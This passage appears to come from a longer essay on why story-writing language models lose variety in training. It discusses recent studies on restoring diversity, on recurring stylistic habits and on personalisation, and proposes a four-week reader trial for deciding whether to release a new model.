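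Banning an overused construction helps only temporarily, since the model can learn to overuse another one that scores well. A developer could instead count recurring constructions across thousands of the model's stories and penalise those that appear much more often than in human fiction. The reward for each story would then depend on the others, unlike with an ordinary rubric. The developer would also need judges who had no part in training to look for patterns that nobody had thought to count.

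### Training that preserves variety

More varied output should improve stability, because readers should tire of it more slowly. It may also serve minority tastes that a model with a narrow range misses. But it doesn't make a preference signal more valid, since varied stories can still be bad. Verbalized sampling is meant to increase variety through the prompt, whereas the methods below change the model.

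Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, taught chat models to recover some of their base models' variety. They generated 12,000 texts by switching between the base model, where the next word was uncertain, and the chat model, for punctuation and more predictable words. They marked the passages from the base model and fine-tuned the chat model on the marked texts, so it learned to start and end such passages by itself.

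With Llama 3.1 8B, the average difference in meaning between stories for the same prompt rose by 48%. Three annotators with technical backgrounds compared the new model with the original on 50 prompts, viewing five stories from each model side by side. They found the new model's stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons. They also found them more diverse in 57.4%, but this result was not statistically significant, so the large gain on the automatic measure of diversity was much less obvious to readers.

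The annotators agreed about quality less often than chance would predict (a kappa of −0.167, on only 14 shared prompts), so Sahu and colleagues dropped the human quality ratings and relied on automatic ones. The average score from a writing-quality reward model rose from 5.93 to 6.65 out of 10, but relevance to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5.

A more ambitious method starts during pretraining. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, labeled pretraining documents with short tags for features such as topic, location and characters. The model learned to write the tags as well as the text. During instruction training, the researchers taught it how to respond to given tags but didn't train it on which tags to choose, so its choices stayed about as varied as in pretraining. When asked for a story, the model might first write the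 tags "Baghdad" and "Mir Hussein", then write a story that fits them.

In the largest model tested, with 2.5 billion parameters, the diversity score for stories was 8.56 for a base model, 6.88 after standard instruction training and 8.30 with the new method. The tags closed about 85% of the gap, with little change in accuracy on standard benchmarks. But Springer and colleagues used the same AI model to write the tags, measure the diversity and judge the quality. They also stopped after imitation training, so they didn't test whether the variety would survive preference training. The full method requires pretraining with tags, so a developer can't add it to a finished model.

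Ordinary fine-tuning on enough human examples can also restore variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same question match:

$$C = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

For the three coffee jokes, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, $C$ is 0.38. After a collapse to 97%, 3% and 0.2%, it is 0.94, so two users would hear the same joke about two and a half times as often.

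The researchers fine-tuned four models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human rate on every survey. Smaller datasets sometimes widened the gap. One model that began close to the human rate rose to 2.2 times that rate before recovering.

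Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap in $C$ between people and a model can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between them. This bound is useful for survey questions with a few possible answers, but much less so for stories. If the KL divergence is only 0.01 per token, the total for a 500-token story is 5, which gives a bound of about 2.2. The gap can never exceed 1, so this bound doesn't limit it any further. A model can also match people's $C$ without matching their choices. For example, a model that told the three jokes 20%, 50% and 30% of the time would have exactly the right $C$ but would favour the wrong joke.

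### The same construction in every story

Researchers usually measure diversity by asking for many outputs to one prompt and checking how much they differ. Readers seldom see many outputs to the same prompt. A reader might ask for a bedtime story on Monday, a wedding toast on Tuesday and a cover letter on Wednesday, and read one version of each. The subjects already differ, so she notices what the three texts share.

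In a small example from *CreativeInstruct*, the original model began three stories about the only person who remembers yesterday with "I woke up to an eerie silence". The improved model's three openings are all different, but two have the form "As [something happened], I noticed". Springer and colleagues' tags have a similar limitation because they describe content but not surface form. A model could set one story in Baghdad and the next on a farm, and still end both with a line about what the silence really meant.

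Suppose such a line appears in 30% of a model's texts, whatever their subject. A reader of ten texts has a 62% chance of seeing it at least three times. That chance stays the same if the model learns to write twice as many plots, but falls to about 1% if the line appears in only 5% of texts.

Developers need to measure how often a model's writing habits recur across unrelated requests, using about as many texts as one person reads in a week. They could compare the result with a week's reading from many human authors. Comparing it with one author would be too lenient, because readers can stop reading a columnist whose habits annoy them, but they encounter a chatbot's habits in one task after another. Fine-tuning on a single author's books removes many familiar AI habits but may replace them with the author's own.

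### Models fitted to one reader

Personalisation addresses disagreement among readers, because a model that accurately predicted each reader's taste could write like Opening A for those who love it and like Opening B for the rest.

Developers can fine-tune a model on one person's choices or add information about that person to the prompt. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kirk and others in which people preferred models fine-tuned on user preference data to both ordinary models and models with personal information in the prompt.

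Their own experiment followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days. One group's model had no personal information, another's had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's had a summary of the person's answers to a survey. Changes in how competent and useful people found the model, and in how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect some of their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information.

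Akbulut and colleagues also note that, in the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, giving a chatbot access to earlier chats had no effect on how appealing people found it. Neither experiment tested prose style or trained models on individual preferences, so they don't show that tailoring a story-writing model to its reader would fail. They suggest that a developer who sees ratings change after adding personalisation should check whether the ratings would have changed over time without it. The five-day study also excluded anyone who missed a session, which may have removed some of the people who liked the model least.

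A model fitted to one reader has less evidence to learn from. Twenty choices between two styles leave a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so a passing mood could easily look like a settled taste. Fitting a model to one reader may also make boredom worse. A reader who picks lyrical openings in her first week could get little else for months, and a reader who enjoys flattery could get more of it.

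### Newer votes and later votes

Collecting new votes on the current model's outputs addresses robustness, and in the experiments described earlier it reduced but did not eliminate overoptimisation. But the new votes may not come from experienced readers. If a developer hires different raters each week, every vote may still reflect a first impression.

Keeping the same raters would capture some of their boredom, but it might capture too much, since people who compare model outputs all day may tire of them sooner than customers do. A developer could correct for this by giving the reward model a count of the similar texts each rater had recently read. The developer would still need to update gradually to prevent swings between styles.

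Collecting ratings after weeks of ordinary use directly tests whether preferences are stable. The best evidence for the value of these ratings is the trial in which warm chatbots lost nearly two thirds of their lead in a month. If a first-day reward gap of 0.4 between two prose styles shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to about 0.15. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two styles that were equally common before training, the model would then write the preferred style 81% of the time instead of 98%.

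Delayed ratings are hard to learn from. By the time they arrive, the developer may have replaced the model, and a low rating for a month's reading doesn't show which sentences caused it. Later approval isn't always more trustworthy, either. It therefore seems more practical to train on quick choices and use a smaller number of delayed ratings to correct them and to decide whether to release the model.

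### An evaluation plan for one writing model

Suppose a developer has trained a new story-writing model and wants to know whether it should replace the current one. The developer recruits 480 people who had no part in the training. Half rarely use chatbots, and half have used them daily for at least six months.

On the first day, before reading anything else, everyone makes 20 choices, each between a story by the new model and one by the current model written to the same prompt. They also compare some of the new model's stories with human ones. After four weeks, they repeat both tasks with fresh stories.

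In between, the developer randomly assigns half of each group to read the new model's stories and the other half to read the current model's. Everyone reads five short stories each weekday, 100 in all, and rates each from 0 to 100. Every Friday they also compare a set of five stories from each model, all on unrelated prompts, and write down any phrase or construction that seems to recur.

Half the people in each reading group see a truthful label on every text. The others know only that some texts may come from an AI. The human stories are necessary here because the effect of an AI label may cancel out when both stories have one.

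| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Rare and daily chatbot users' choices on the first day | The difference that goes with past chatbot use, though the two groups may also differ in other ways |
| Week-four choices by readers of the new model and readers of the current one | The effect of which style people have been reading, since both groups have had the same time and practice |
| Choices between single stories and choices between sets of five | Whether repetition across stories changes the preferred model |
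| Labelled and unlabelled choices between AI and human stories | The effect of knowing the source |
| Week-four ratings by the two reading groups | Which model people like more after living with it |

The week-four ratings should count most in the decision. After 100 stories, people may choose the other model just for a change, which would make both models look worse to their own readers. The daily ratings avoid that problem because each person rates only the model she has been reading. The developer should also compare how many people leave each group and include the last ratings from those who leave.

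The other comparisons help explain a poor result. If readers prefer the new model's work when comparing single stories but not when comparing sets, the developer should look at the constructions that readers wrote down. If the model's ratings fall only among people who see labels, rewriting its sentences may not help much.

Before the trial, the developer writes down that it will count against the new model if it wins the first-day choices but its readers rate their stories lower in the fourth week than the current model's readers rate theirs. For example, the new model might win 62% of first-day choices and lead by 70 points to 66 in the first week, then trail by 61 to 65 in the fourth. With 240 people in each reading group and a standard deviation of 15 points between people's average ratings, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.7 points. The four-point deficit would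 exceed this margin, so the developer would keep the current model regardless of the new one's reward score.
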